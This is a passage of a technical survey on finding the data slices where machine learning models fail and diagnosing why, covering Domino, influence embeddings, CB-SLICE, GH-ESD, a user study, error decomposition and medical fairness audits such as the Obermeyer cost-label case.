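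$$\sum_{i}\log\sum_{j} P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,P(y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where *S*<sub>j</sub> is group *j* and *z*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub> and *ŷ*<sub>i</sub> are the embedding, true label and prediction for example *i*. The setting γ controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding.

Suppose a photograph of a bird lies equally close to two groups of equal size, both mostly of birds. The model answers "no bird" for 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. If it also missed the bird in this photograph, the odds are 9 to 1 that the photograph belongs to the first group when γ is 1. Eyuboglu and colleagues set γ to 10, which raises the odds to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to 1, so the photograph's embedding would have to be much closer to the second group for the photograph to be placed there. A high γ gives groups with very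 uniform errors but sometimes makes the groups less coherent. Domino then reports the groups in which labels and predictions disagree most.

To describe a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of its members, subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a slice of vintage cars might be "car". For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the candidate phrases were "a photo of" followed by each of 10,000 common English words. A list like that has no phrase for a relation between objects, such as a giraffe behind a fence.

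Eyuboglu and colleagues needed models with known failures to test Domino, so they created 1,235 settings from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they altered the data to plant a failing slice, trained a model and confirmed that its accuracy was at least 10 percentage points lower on that slice.

| Planted failure | What they changed in the data | Settings |
|---|---|---|
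| Rare slice | One subclass makes up only 1–10% of its class | 202 |
| Correlation slice | A feature correlates with the label (strength 0.2–0.8), so the model may fail where they disagree | 706 |
| Noisy-label slice | 1–30% of the labels in one subclass are wrong | 327 |

Domino found 36% of the planted slices, while the earlier methods found at most 23%. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% of the rare settings, 41% of the correlation settings and 39% of the noisy-label settings. Domino missed nearly two-thirds of the planted slices, so a search that finds no failures doesn't show that a model has none. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that such tools could create a false sense of security.

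Some parts of Domino helped less than expected. With trained models on photographs, CLIP did no better than an embedding made from images alone, although both beat the tested model's own internal representation by nearly 15 points. On correlation slices, which made up 57% of the settings, simply sorting examples by true label and prediction, without using the embeddings, worked better than the mixture model. For the collapsed-lung models that relied on chest drains, for instance, a list of missed cases would already point to patients without drains.

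### Grouping errors by their cause in the training data

Two photographs can look alike and still fool a model for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore ask for more than a shared visible feature: the errors in a slice should be wrong for the same reason. They look for that reason in the training data, using an influence function. This estimates how the loss on a test example *z* would change if the model had trained without the example *z*′:

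$$I(z',z)=\nabla L(z')^{\mathsf T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

The gradient ∇*L* describes how the loss on an example changes as the model's parameters change, and *H* describes the curvature of the training loss. Two test errors belong together if the same training examples helped or harmed both. Comparing errors directly would require one number per training example for each error, so the method compresses these into an influence embedding of 100 numbers and clusters the embeddings.

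If only the model's last layer is used, the similarity of two examples is (*y* − *p*)·(*y*′ − *p*′) times *x*·*x*′, where *x* is the layer's representation of an example, *p* lists the predicted probabilities, and *y* has a 1 for the true class and a 0 for the others. Suppose there are two classes, and two images have nearly identical representations, with *x*·*x*′ about 1. If both images have the same true class and the model gives it a probability of 0.1 in each, the similarity is 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62. If the model instead gets the second image right with a probability of 0.9, the similarity is 0.18. If it makes the opposite mistake on the second image with the same confidence, the similarity is −1.62. The method therefore tends to separate missed birds from falsely detected ones without a setting like γ.

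On Domino's benchmark, Wang and colleagues measured precision at 10, the share of a discovered slice's ten most typical members that belong to the planted slice. For rare slices in photographs, influence embeddings scored 0.65 and Domino scored 0.40. Influence embeddings scored higher in eight of nine combinations of data type and planted failure, and Domino scored higher for noisy labels in brain recordings.

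They also found groups that grouping images by visual similarity would probably miss. In an ImageNet classifier, one slice mixed vine snakes with analog clocks. The training images that most harmed this slice all contained clock hands, which resemble snakes.

In another case, a news classifier made 475 errors on 7,600 stories. Nine slices with a combined accuracy of 3% contained about 92% of those errors. One slice held 45 business stories, all of which the model had labeled world news, perhaps because they mentioned countries. The slice's 0% accuracy doesn't describe business stories that mention countries in general, because the clustering used the model's errors and could have put similar, correctly classified stories in another cluster.

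### Grouping errors by mistaken concepts

*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) applies slice discovery to concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people can understand, such as "medium size" or "lake background" for a photograph of a bird, and then predict the class from those concepts alone. A developer can therefore change one concept by hand and see how the predicted class changes.

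CB-SLICE starts with the examples that the model got wrong and looks for the concepts with the most influence on the answers. If the model gives concept *i* a probability *c*<sub>i</sub>, the concept's score is

$$T_i=(1-c_i)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y_{c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y)+c_i\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat y_{c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y)$$

where *ŷ* is the original set of class probabilities, and the other two are the probabilities after setting the concept to absent (0) or present (1). *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical.

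Suppose the model assigns "medium size" a probability of 0.8 and "waterbird" a probability of 0.9. Setting the concept to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 0.3, a divergence of 1.03. Setting it to present raises the probability to 0.95, a divergence of 0.02. The score is 0.2 × 1.03 + 0.8 × 0.02, or about 0.22. A concept that had no effect on the second stage's prediction would score zero. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the highest-scoring concepts.

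It then clusters the errors by those concepts, using log(*c*/(1 − *c*)) in place of each probability *c*. The clustering minimizes

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{GMM}}+\lambda(\mathcal L_{\mathrm{true}}+\mathcal L_{\mathrm{pred}})$$

The first term is low when the clusters fit the data well. The other two are low when knowing an example's cluster is enough to predict its true concepts and the concepts the model assigned to it. Together, the three terms favor clusters of examples on which the model makes the same concept mistakes.

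To name a slice, CB-SLICE alters each concept again and applies the same formula to the probabilities of belonging to each slice. The concepts whose alteration changes these probabilities most become the slice's keywords. A keyword therefore identifies a concept that sets the slice apart, but correcting that concept wouldn't necessarily correct the model's answer.

Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with several other methods. One of them, *HiBug2* (2025), uses a language model to propose attributes, tags every image with them, and searches combinations of tags. The scores below are precision at 10 for models that learned the two stages one after the other.

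| Dataset and known failures | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: birds against an unusual background | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| CelebA: blond men, women with heavy makeup | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| MetaShift: cats outdoors, dogs indoors | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| MNIST-Sum: rare pairs of digits | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.95 |

In all four datasets, the concept list included the features that defined the known failures, such as background and hair color. The test therefore shows that CB-SLICE can pick the right features from a list, which is easier than finding features missing from it. CB-SLICE also found some failures that nobody had planted. In one, the model misread a handwritten 3 as a 2 and gave a sum of 5 instead of 6. Konforti and colleagues judged these extra slices only by inspecting them.

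Because CB-SLICE clusters only errors, every slice it reports has 0% accuracy. Yet the model in the Waterbirds test classified about 80% of landbirds on water correctly. A user who saw only the slice could badly overestimate how often the model fails on such images.

### Proposing hypotheses before looking for slices

In object detection, where a model locates each object in an image, an embedding of the whole image may not capture the cause of an error. For example, a detector can find nine cars in a street and miss the tenth because a person is standing in front of it. *GH-ESD* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead starts with hypotheses in words, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person". A language model generates some of them from general knowledge of what makes detection hard and others from captions of regions in the dataset's images.

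A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then examines each region where the detector was right or wrong and says whether the hypothesis fits. Before answering, it gives "yes" and "no" numerical scores, *z*<sub>yes</sub> and *z*<sub>no</sub>, which GH-ESD converts into a matching score between 0 and 1:

$$c=\frac{e^{z_{\mathrm{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\mathrm{yes}}}+e^{z_{\mathrm{no}}}}$$

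If "yes" scores 2 higher than "no", for instance, *c* is 0.88.

If the hypothesis describes a real weakness, errors should become more common as the matching score rises. GH-ESD takes the regions that score above 0.5, sorts them and moves a window along the list. In each window it fits a straight line to the errors, and it uses the steepest slope as the test result:

$$\mathrm{Trend}(h)=\max_{w}\,\mathrm{slope}_w$$

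It accepts the hypothesis if this is above 0.2, meaning the error rate rises by more than 2 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in the matching score.

Taking the steepest slope makes the test vulnerable to chance. In a window of five regions with evenly spaced scores from 0.90 to 0.94, a single error at the top score gives a slope of 20, a hundred times the threshold. Zhang and colleagues also tried requiring a strong, statistically significant rank correlation. This performed about as well, and its results remained stable after a correction for multiple testing.

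The benchmark came from running four detectors on about 12,000 images, and three researchers defined 21 kinds of detection failure from the errors. GH-ESD had a precision at 10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2. Precision at 5 was almost the same when both used the same language model, at 0.78 for GH-ESD and 0.77 for HiBug2.

GH-ESD's list was also far shorter, with 102 slices against 3,666 for HiBug2. Of GH-ESD's slices, 74% matched one of the researchers' failures, compared with 36% of HiBug2's. GH-ESD's slices covered 90% of those failures, compared with 71% for HiBug2. The same language model wrote GH-ESD's hypotheses and judged these matches, which may have helped GH-ESD.

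Hypotheses from general knowledge alone had a precision of 0.62, compared with 0.21 for those from the dataset's captions alone. Much of GH-ESD's success therefore came from failures that a language model could list without using any images. Such a list is an easy way to check for foreseeable problems, but it helps less with surprising ones.

The four methods differ in what they require:

| Method | Labels | Access to the tested model | Other requirements |
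|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | True labels | Predictions only | An image–text embedding that suits the data |
| Influence embeddings | True labels | Parameters and gradients | The training data |
| CB-SLICE | True labels and concept labels | Must be a concept bottleneck model | A concept list that can describe the failures |
| GH-ESD | True labels and object locations | Predictions only | A language model and a vision-language model |

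Domino's requirement can take a lot of data to meet outside everyday photography. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained one of their X-ray embeddings on 89,651 pairs of X-rays and radiologists' reports.

### What people conclude from a slice

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people who look at discovered slices form correct beliefs about a model. They trained a model to recognize objects in everyday photographs and did not plant any failures in it. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four slices from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and four random sets of errors, for a total of 60 slices. Every error was a case where the model missed an object that was in the photograph.

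The participants were 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 slices without knowing which method had produced them. For each slice, the participant looked at 20 images, wrote a hypothesis describing one group on which the model did badly, marked the images that fitted the description and rated how hard it was to write. The study collected 180 hypotheses, three for each slice.

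To check each hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by similarity to the description, then looked through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fitted. They dropped hypotheses with fewer than 15 matching images, which left 136. A hypothesis counted as correct if the model's accuracy on the matching images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked as most typical of the object. They used typical photographs as the baseline because CLIP tends to retrieve clear views. For example, the model recognized broccoli in 88% of the typical photographs but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs.

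| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct hypotheses | 35% | 49% | 73% |
| Standard error, in points | 6.7 | 7.9 | 6.8 |
| Images that fitted the description, out of 20 | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 hypotheses (51%) were correct. Participants found slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors, and PlaneSpot's slices looked as coherent as Domino's. But only Domino's slices had a statistically significant advantage over random errors in the correctness of hypotheses. The difference in correctness between the two algorithms was not significant.

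Coherence barely predicted correctness. Among hypotheses based on the two algorithms' slices, the correlation between the number of images that fitted the description and whether the hypothesis was correct was 0.06. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60% of hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from these slices.

Suppose, as in an example from Plumb and colleagues, that a model recognizes 90% of zebras photographed with people. If there are 300 such photographs, it misses 30. A method that searches for errors may return 20 of those 30, and everyone who sees them will describe them as "zebras with people". The description fits all 20 images, and the model's accuracy on them is 0%, but its accuracy on all zebras photographed with people is 90%. Coherence measures how alike the images in the slice are, so it doesn't account for similar images left out.

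People also disagreed about what the slices showed. All three participants gave equivalent descriptions for 25% of the algorithms' slices, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, each gave a different description. Two engineers looking at the same slice could easily collect different training data.

The success rates are less certain than the ranking of the methods. Two other ways of retrieving and comparing images gave overall rates of 37% and 68% instead of 51%, though Domino always came first and random errors last. None of the three showed a link with coherence. The retrieved images came from the same test set that the algorithms had searched, so some may have been used both to form a hypothesis and to help confirm it. The study covered only one model and 15 students. Doctors looking at medical images, for example, might notice features that students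 would miss.

### Planted failures and unknown ones

The benchmark scores for Domino, CB-SLICE and GH-ESD measure how well each method recovers failures that researchers had already defined. These scores could be too optimistic, because an unknown failure may depend on a feature that no dataset labels and no embedding captures well. They could also be too low, because a trained model may have weaknesses besides the planted one, and a method gets no credit for finding those. To address this, Eyuboglu and colleagues also simulated predictions with random errors outside the planted slice. Zhang and colleagues replaced every error outside their defined slices with the correct answer. Both steps make scoring cleaner, but they also remove the unexpected failures that a real search is meant to find.

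Precision at 10 doesn't penalize meaningless slices, because it scores each planted slice against its best match among all the slices a method returns. A method that returned 20 slices, 18 of them meaningless, could get a perfect score on a dataset with two planted failures, even though someone debugging a real model wouldn't know which two mattered.

Counting false leads requires knowing every failure the model has. Plumb and colleagues built SpotCheck to create models whose failures are known. It generates simple pictures of shapes and trains models to detect squares. The training labels are deliberately wrong for certain combinations, such as a square with a circle, so the models are almost always wrong on those combinations and about 99% accurate elsewhere. In Wang and colleagues' version of the test, influence embeddings found 91% of the failures, PlaneSpot 85% and Domino 64%. False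 leads made up 15% of the reported slices for influence embeddings and 7% for each of the other two.

PlaneSpot did much better than Domino on SpotCheck's artificial pictures but worse in the user study, although the difference in the study could be due to chance. Real failures are also much less clear-cut than SpotCheck's. The user study counted any gap of 20 points or more as a failure.

Scores also depend on how researchers prepare the same dataset. On Waterbirds, Domino had a precision at 10 of 1.00 in Zhang and colleagues' test and between 0.53 and 0.72 in Konforti and colleagues' test. Birds on unusual backgrounds are common in the dataset's official validation set. Konforti and colleagues instead drew their validation set from the training data, where such birds are rare. Their set is closer to data collected in the ordinary way.

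### Does newer work answer the user study?

Johnson and colleagues recommended tools that let people test a hypothesis as soon as they form it, and several newer tools allow this. The method in *What Is Wrong with My Model?* tries to collect every example that fits a written description, whether or not the model got it right. In the zebra example, it would collect the 270 successes along with the 30 failures. GH-ESD also includes correct detections when it tests a hypothesis.

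HiBug2 measures performance on all the images that share a set of tags. It can produce far too many slices to check by hand (4,808 for one detector of cars and pedestrians), and it accepts slices of as few as ten images, so some of the low scores are probably due to chance. It also predicts new failing slices, either by replacing a tag with a similar one or by asking a language model. When its developers tested an image classifier on the predicted slices, performance was on average 7.6% lower on those found by replacing tags and 18.4% lower on those suggested by the language model. This is better evidence than a low score on a slice chosen for its errors, because the predictions could have been wrong.

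Quick testing can still mislead if the sample is small. In *VISLIX* (2025), which presents an interactive tool for examining detectors, an expert searched for cars in snow and adjusted a slider to choose which matches to include. In the resulting slice, the detector found 27% of the cars, missed 8, and made 5 false detections. This implies that it found 3 of 11 cars, so the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 10% to 57%. Moving the slider while looking at the errors can exaggerate the problem further.

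CB-SLICE leaves out the model's successes, so it doesn't address the main problem in the user study. GH-ESD and HiBug2 do address it, and they also generate descriptions, so users no longer have to guess what a set of images has in common. But the main results for both are benchmark scores and gains from retraining, which don't show how often users form correct beliefs about the model.

Until someone repeats the user study with these tools, their users need to check the conclusions themselves. Suppose one person describes a slice as "giraffes behind trees" and another as "distant giraffes". Testing the model on a fresh sample of near and distant giraffes, with and without trees, can show which description fits its errors better. If the model misses 40% of distant giraffes and 10% of near ones, whether or not there are trees, the second description is better. Training on more photographs of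 giraffes behind trees would then do little to fix the model unless the giraffes were also far away.

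## What does a failing slice reveal about the cause?

A failing slice shows where a model makes its errors, but the same error rate can have several causes. Suppose a model gets 40% of the cases in a slice wrong and 4% elsewhere. It may have had too few such cases in training, or the recorded information may not be enough for anyone to predict them. More training data would help only in the first situation. Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, make the same distinction between groups on which a model does worse than it could and groups for which the best achievable performance is lower.

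### Six possible causes

| Possible cause | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Too few training examples | Retrain on samples of different sizes and see whether the slice's error falls as they grow | Collect more examples from the slice |
| Spurious correlation | Alter only the suspected feature and see whether the predictions change | Training data without the link, or a training method that discourages its use |
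| Model too simple for the slice | Train a more flexible model on the same data and compare the two on held-out cases | Use the more flexible model |
| Wrong or biased labels | Have experts relabel a sample without seeing the old labels, or compare the label with another measure of the same thing | Correct the labels or choose a different one |
| Missing inputs | Record an extra input for a sample of cases and see whether error falls | Add the input |
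| Inherently harder cases | Rule out the other five | Show the uncertainty, refer cases to a person or restrict the model's use |

A failing slice's small size is, on its own, weak evidence that the cause is a lack of training data. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) predicted deaths in intensive care from the notes of 25,879 patients. Hispanic patients made up only 3.4% of the sample, yet the model had its lowest error on them. Copying existing examples is also a poor test of whether more data would help, because copies add no information. *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* gave women's records more weight by copying them, and the performance gap between the sexes remained. Records from new patients might still have narrowed it.

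Altering a feature is a better test for a spurious correlation than sorting cases by it, as the collapsed-lung models described earlier show. If a model misses more collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain, it may be relying on the drain, but those patients may also have milder collapses that are harder to see. Erasing the drain from an image and running the model again isolates the drain's effect, because nothing else about the patient changes.

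Xu and Vreeken give an example of a model that was too simple. They trained two models on the same US census data to predict who had a high income, then searched for a slice where the models' error rates differed. Among people without a PhD who had capital gains between about $2,600 and $95,700, logistic regression, which adds up a weighted contribution from each input, was wrong 20% of the time. Gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, was wrong 3% of the time. Both models had the same labels and inputs, so most of the simpler model's errors in this slice were avoidable. The true difference may be somewhat smaller, because they found the slice by searching for a difference.

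Wrong labels distort the test as well as the training. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 patients in a slice are sick, but doctors recorded 100 of them as healthy. A model that identified every sick patient and made no mistakes would appear to make 100 false positives, an error rate of 10%. Only diagnosing those 100 patients again would show that the model was right.

Wrong labels for one group do more harm when the model can recognize that group. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers marked 25% of one group's positive cases as negative in the training data. The group's results worsened more when the images gave stronger clues to group membership. When the clues were limited (an AUROC below 0.9 for predicting the group), the results did not worsen significantly, because the model learned the correct pattern from everyone else.

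Missing inputs and inherent difficulty produce the same kind of error because both leave the outcome uncertain given the recorded inputs, but only errors from missing inputs can be reduced by measuring something else. In census data, Chen and colleagues found that a model missed 41.2% of high-earning women in executive or managerial jobs, compared with 15.7% of the men. In other jobs, it missed 54.3% of high-earning women and 46.1% of the men. One possible reason is that the recorded inputs predict managers' pay better for men than for women. If so, more specific job categories could narrow the gap, and an auditor could test this on a small sample before paying to collect them for everyone.

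Some gaps in accuracy mostly reflect the base rate. A model that always answers "no" is right 92% of the time on a slice where 8% of cases are positive, but 39% of the time on one where 61% are. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports slices of chest X-rays with base rates across the same range and accuracies from 61% to 92%. Base rates didn't explain every gap, however. One slice had relatively few positive cases, yet its accuracy was 10.1 percentage points lower. Another had a significant gap in AUROC, which does not depend directly on the base rate.

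Causes can also combine, which makes automatic diagnosis unreliable. *KAISEN* (2026), a method for auditing clinical models, measures how much predictions depend on a proxy for group membership and how noisy the labels are. When researchers planted a single cause in a diabetes dataset, the method identified it in every run. When they planted both causes in a small validation test, it attributed the failure to the model in four runs and to the labels in two. They advise users to read the output as a ranking of explanations.

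### Splitting a gap into bias, variance and noise

Chen and colleagues give a mathematical version of part of this list. They imagine training the same kind of model many times, each time on a different random sample of the same size. For one case, let *p* be the true probability of a positive outcome given the recorded inputs, *s* the score from one trained model and *s̄* the average score across all of them. If *y* is 1 for a positive outcome and 0 for a negative one, the expected squared error is

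$$\mathbb{E}[(s-y)^2]=\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{(\bar s-p)^2}_{\text{bias}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[(s-\bar s)^2]}_{\text{variance}}$$

Noise is the error that would remain with the best possible score. Bias, which here has a technical meaning unrelated to one-sided errors, is the squared distance between the average model and that best score. Variance measures how much the score depends on which training sample the model happened to get. Averaging each term over the cases in a slice splits the slice's error into three parts, so the gap between two slices splits in the same way:

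$$\text{gap}=\bigl|(N_1-N_0)+(B_1-B_0)+(V_1-V_0)\bigr|$$

In this invented example, all cases in a slice have the same true probability, and the model gives each slice one of two equally likely scores, depending on the training sample.

| | Slice 1 | Slice 0 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.7 | 0.9 | |
| Possible scores | 0.4 or 0.6 | 0.85 or 0.95 | |
| Noise | 0.2100 | 0.0900 | 0.1200 |
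| Bias | 0.0400 | 0.0000 | 0.0400 |
| Variance | 0.0100 | 0.0025 | 0.0075 |
| Total error | 0.2600 | 0.0925 | 0.1675 |

With more training data, each sample would be more like the next, so the scores on slice 1 would settle at 0.5 and their variance would disappear. But the average score would still be 0.5 when it should be 0.7, and the outcomes would be as uncertain as before. Unlimited data would therefore reduce the gap only from 0.1675 to 0.16.

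This reasoning assumes that the new data come from the same source and that the type of model stays the same. Developers with more data can often use a more flexible model, which also reduces bias. Adding examples from only one slice can instead make a rigid model fit that slice better and the others worse. For yes-or-no decisions, the split needs adjusted weights because variance can help. If most versions of a model get a case wrong, a version that predicts differently gets it right.

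Error from too few examples is mainly variance, error from an overly simple model is mainly bias, and error from missing inputs or inherent difficulty is mainly noise. If the noise differs between two groups, the only ways to close the gap are to add informative inputs or to make predictions worse than necessary, usually for the easier group. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend looking at data collection before forcing a model to have equal error rates.

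Variance is fairly easy to estimate by retraining on resampled data. Errors that recur in every retrained model must have another cause. *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations* (2026) uses a thought experiment to list several possible causes, including noisier labels, an omitted variable and a model that fails to represent distinctions the group needs. Noise is much harder to estimate. On the census data, one method put the lowest possible error rate at 10–19% for men and 4–7% for women, while another put it at 0.1–4.0% and 0.1–2.7%. Both results suggest that men's incomes may be harder to predict, but they differ on how much of the error could be removed. Comparing two models avoids part of this problem because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

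The census results also show that different errors in the same dataset can need different remedies. The gap in false negatives between men and women fell by 40% as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. Chen and colleagues extended the learning curves, which plot error against the amount of data, and estimated that unlimited data would leave gaps of about 4 percentage points in false negatives and 8 in false positives. The gaps in their main test were 6 and 8 points, so more data of the same kind would do little to reduce the gap in false positives.

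### When the label measures the wrong thing

All three parts of the split depend on the recorded label, so Chen and colleagues' method can't detect a label that measures the wrong thing. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard example, a commercial model that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The care was meant for patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost. Race was not one of its inputs.

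Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients whose scores reached the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

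An auditor who compared the model's predictions with its label, cost, would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients' actual costs averaged $5,147 and white patients' $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. Recalibrating each group's predictions against cost would have raised Black patients' predicted costs by only 3–4% relative to white patients', and nearly all of the difference in health between Black and white patients with the same score would have remained.

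The scores were misleading because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues discuss possible reasons, including barriers to getting care, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Whatever the reasons, an accurate prediction of cost gives a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient. More data or a more flexible model would only reproduce that difference more accurately.

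Recalibrating against cost could even create the harm in a model that didn't have it. Suppose a model predicts costs of $10,000 for equally sick Black and white patients, but the actual costs are $8,200 for the Black patients and $10,000 for the white patients. Correcting the model's overestimate of Black patients' costs would lower their predictions to $8,200 and rank them below white patients who are no sicker.

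To find this kind of problem, an auditor needs a second measure of what the model is supposed to predict. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their label and examined the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
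| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels seem like reasonable ways to find patients who need help, but the share of Black patients selected nearly doubles between the first and the last. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable measure of how much care people use. Chronic conditions are an imperfect label too, because people with poor access to care may have undiagnosed illnesses. But the blood pressure and laboratory results, which do not depend on a doctor's diagnosis, support the same conclusion.

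The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. At the same scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process. Testing alternative labels doesn't always require much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method that compared these three labels using 1,024 patients, 3% of those available.

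### When even the best model has a gap

Two slices can have different error rates even with correct labels, ample data and a well-chosen model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that this is the normal result when the slices' data distributions differ.

Suppose the best possible model is wrong about 5% of patients with clear symptoms and 40% of patients with ambiguous symptoms. If 60% of the patients in a slice have ambiguous symptoms, the model's error rate on the slice is 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 40% = 26%. If only 20% of the other patients have ambiguous symptoms, its error rate on them is 12%. The model treats patients with the same symptoms the same way whether or not they are in the slice, and nobody could improve it without new information.

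Pfohl and colleagues propose a controlled comparison to identify gaps like this one. The auditor chooses a variable *V*, such as the type of symptoms, and reweights the whole population so that *V* has the same distribution as in slice *a*. Each person's weight is proportional to P(*a* | *V*), the probability that someone with that value of *V* belongs to the slice. The test statistic is

$$T_a=\text{error in slice }a-\text{error in the reweighted population}$$

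In the example, reweighting makes 60% of the population ambiguous and raises its error rate to 26%, so *T* is zero and the mix of symptoms explains the gap. If the model were instead wrong about 50% of the ambiguous patients in the slice and 40% of those outside it, the slice's error rate would be 32% and the reweighted population's would be 26.8%. *T* would then be 5.2 percentage points, and the auditor would need another explanation for that part of the gap.

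The right choice of *V* depends on what made the slices differ. The table gives four simple patterns for models that do not use slice membership as an input.

| Pattern | Invented example | What to hold constant |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift: the inputs differ, but the same inputs imply the same risk | One clinic has older patients | The inputs |
| Label shift: the base rate differs, but a case of the disease looks the same | An infection is more common in one city | The true outcome |
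| Outcome shift: the same inputs imply different risks | Unrecorded smoking is more common in one group | Neither is enough |
| Presentation shift: the same disease looks different | Symptoms of a heart attack differ between men and women | Neither is enough |

For the last two patterns, the best model would use slice membership as an input. Differences in its performance would then follow from differences in the distribution of its scores, so the auditor could hold the score constant. The data can contradict these causal assumptions but not fully confirm them. For example, if *T* is clearly above zero after the auditor holds every input constant, simple covariate shift can't be the whole explanation.

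Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census data, where they did not know the true causal pattern. Differences in the inputs explained much of the variation in performance between racial and ethnic groups when the task was to predict an income above $50,000, but generally not when it was to predict enrollment in public health insurance. Adding race and ethnicity as an input improved the insurance predictions for nearly every group, which suggests that the insurance model was missing information associated with group membership.

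A gap can be avoidable even when *T* is zero. Suppose the model in the symptoms example had few ambiguous patients in its training data and gets 70% of them wrong, both inside and outside the slice. The error rate is 44% on the slice and 18% on the other patients. Reweighting raises the population's rate to 44%, so *T* is still zero, even though the best model would get only 26% of the slice wrong. The comparison links the errors to ambiguous symptoms, but it can't show whether better training would prevent them.

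The method also becomes uninformative when nearly everyone with a given set of inputs belongs to the slice, because the reweighted population is then mostly the slice itself. Unrepresentative data are another problem. If a hospital's records leave out many sick people from one group, both the ordinary and the controlled comparisons can be wrong unless the auditor knows why they are missing.

### What group averages miss

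These comparisons involve different people, so an unrecorded difference between them can always distort the result. A paired test gives the model two versions of the same case that differ in one detail. In *Disparity Laundering*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) wrote 120 case descriptions from real emergency department records and changed only the word for the patient's race. Teams of five copies of a language model discussed each case and assigned an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The study used five models and four ways of organizing the discussion, for 20 setups.

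In all 20, the Black version received more urgent care on average. The difference was small, between 0.019 and 0.069 of a level, equivalent to moving 2 to 7 of every 100 patients up one level. But the direction was consistent. In 60 separate runs, the Black version's average was more urgent 57 times, and the two versions tied three times. When the models answered alone, changing the word changed the urgency in 6.2–10.6% of readings. With Llama, the Black version was more urgent in 99 of those changes and less urgent in 11.

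Accuracy hardly differed between the white and Black versions. Each model's average error against the hospital's recorded urgency level differed by at most 0.034 of a level, although only 60 cases had a recorded level. Average error can be the same even when a model rates one group as more urgent. Suppose two patients should both be at level 3, and a model puts the white versions at 4 and 3 and the Black versions at 3 and 2. The average error is half a level for both groups, but the model rates each Black version one level more urgent than the white version.

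The study also shows why a remedy has to act where the cause enters. Removing every mention of race just before the final decision changed the gap by no more than about 0.02, because the word had already influenced the urgency levels that the copies passed on. Asking each copy to correct its own bias widened the gap in 17 of the 20 setups. Removing the word from the original descriptions made both versions identical, which necessarily eliminated the gap, and changed accuracy by at most 0.04 of a level.

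All the cases came from one emergency department source, and each team used a single model, so other systems might behave differently. A paired test also detects only the effect of the detail it changes. The model in Obermeyer and colleagues' study did not use race as an input, so changing a patient's recorded race would not have changed the score. The model would have passed a paired test on race even though Black patients had to be sicker than white patients to qualify for help.

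## How are a model's probabilities corrected slice by slice?

To recalibrate a model, a developer runs it on held-out data, compares its scores with the outcomes, and fits a rule for correcting each score. The simplest rules use only the score, while multicalibration also uses which slices a case belongs to.

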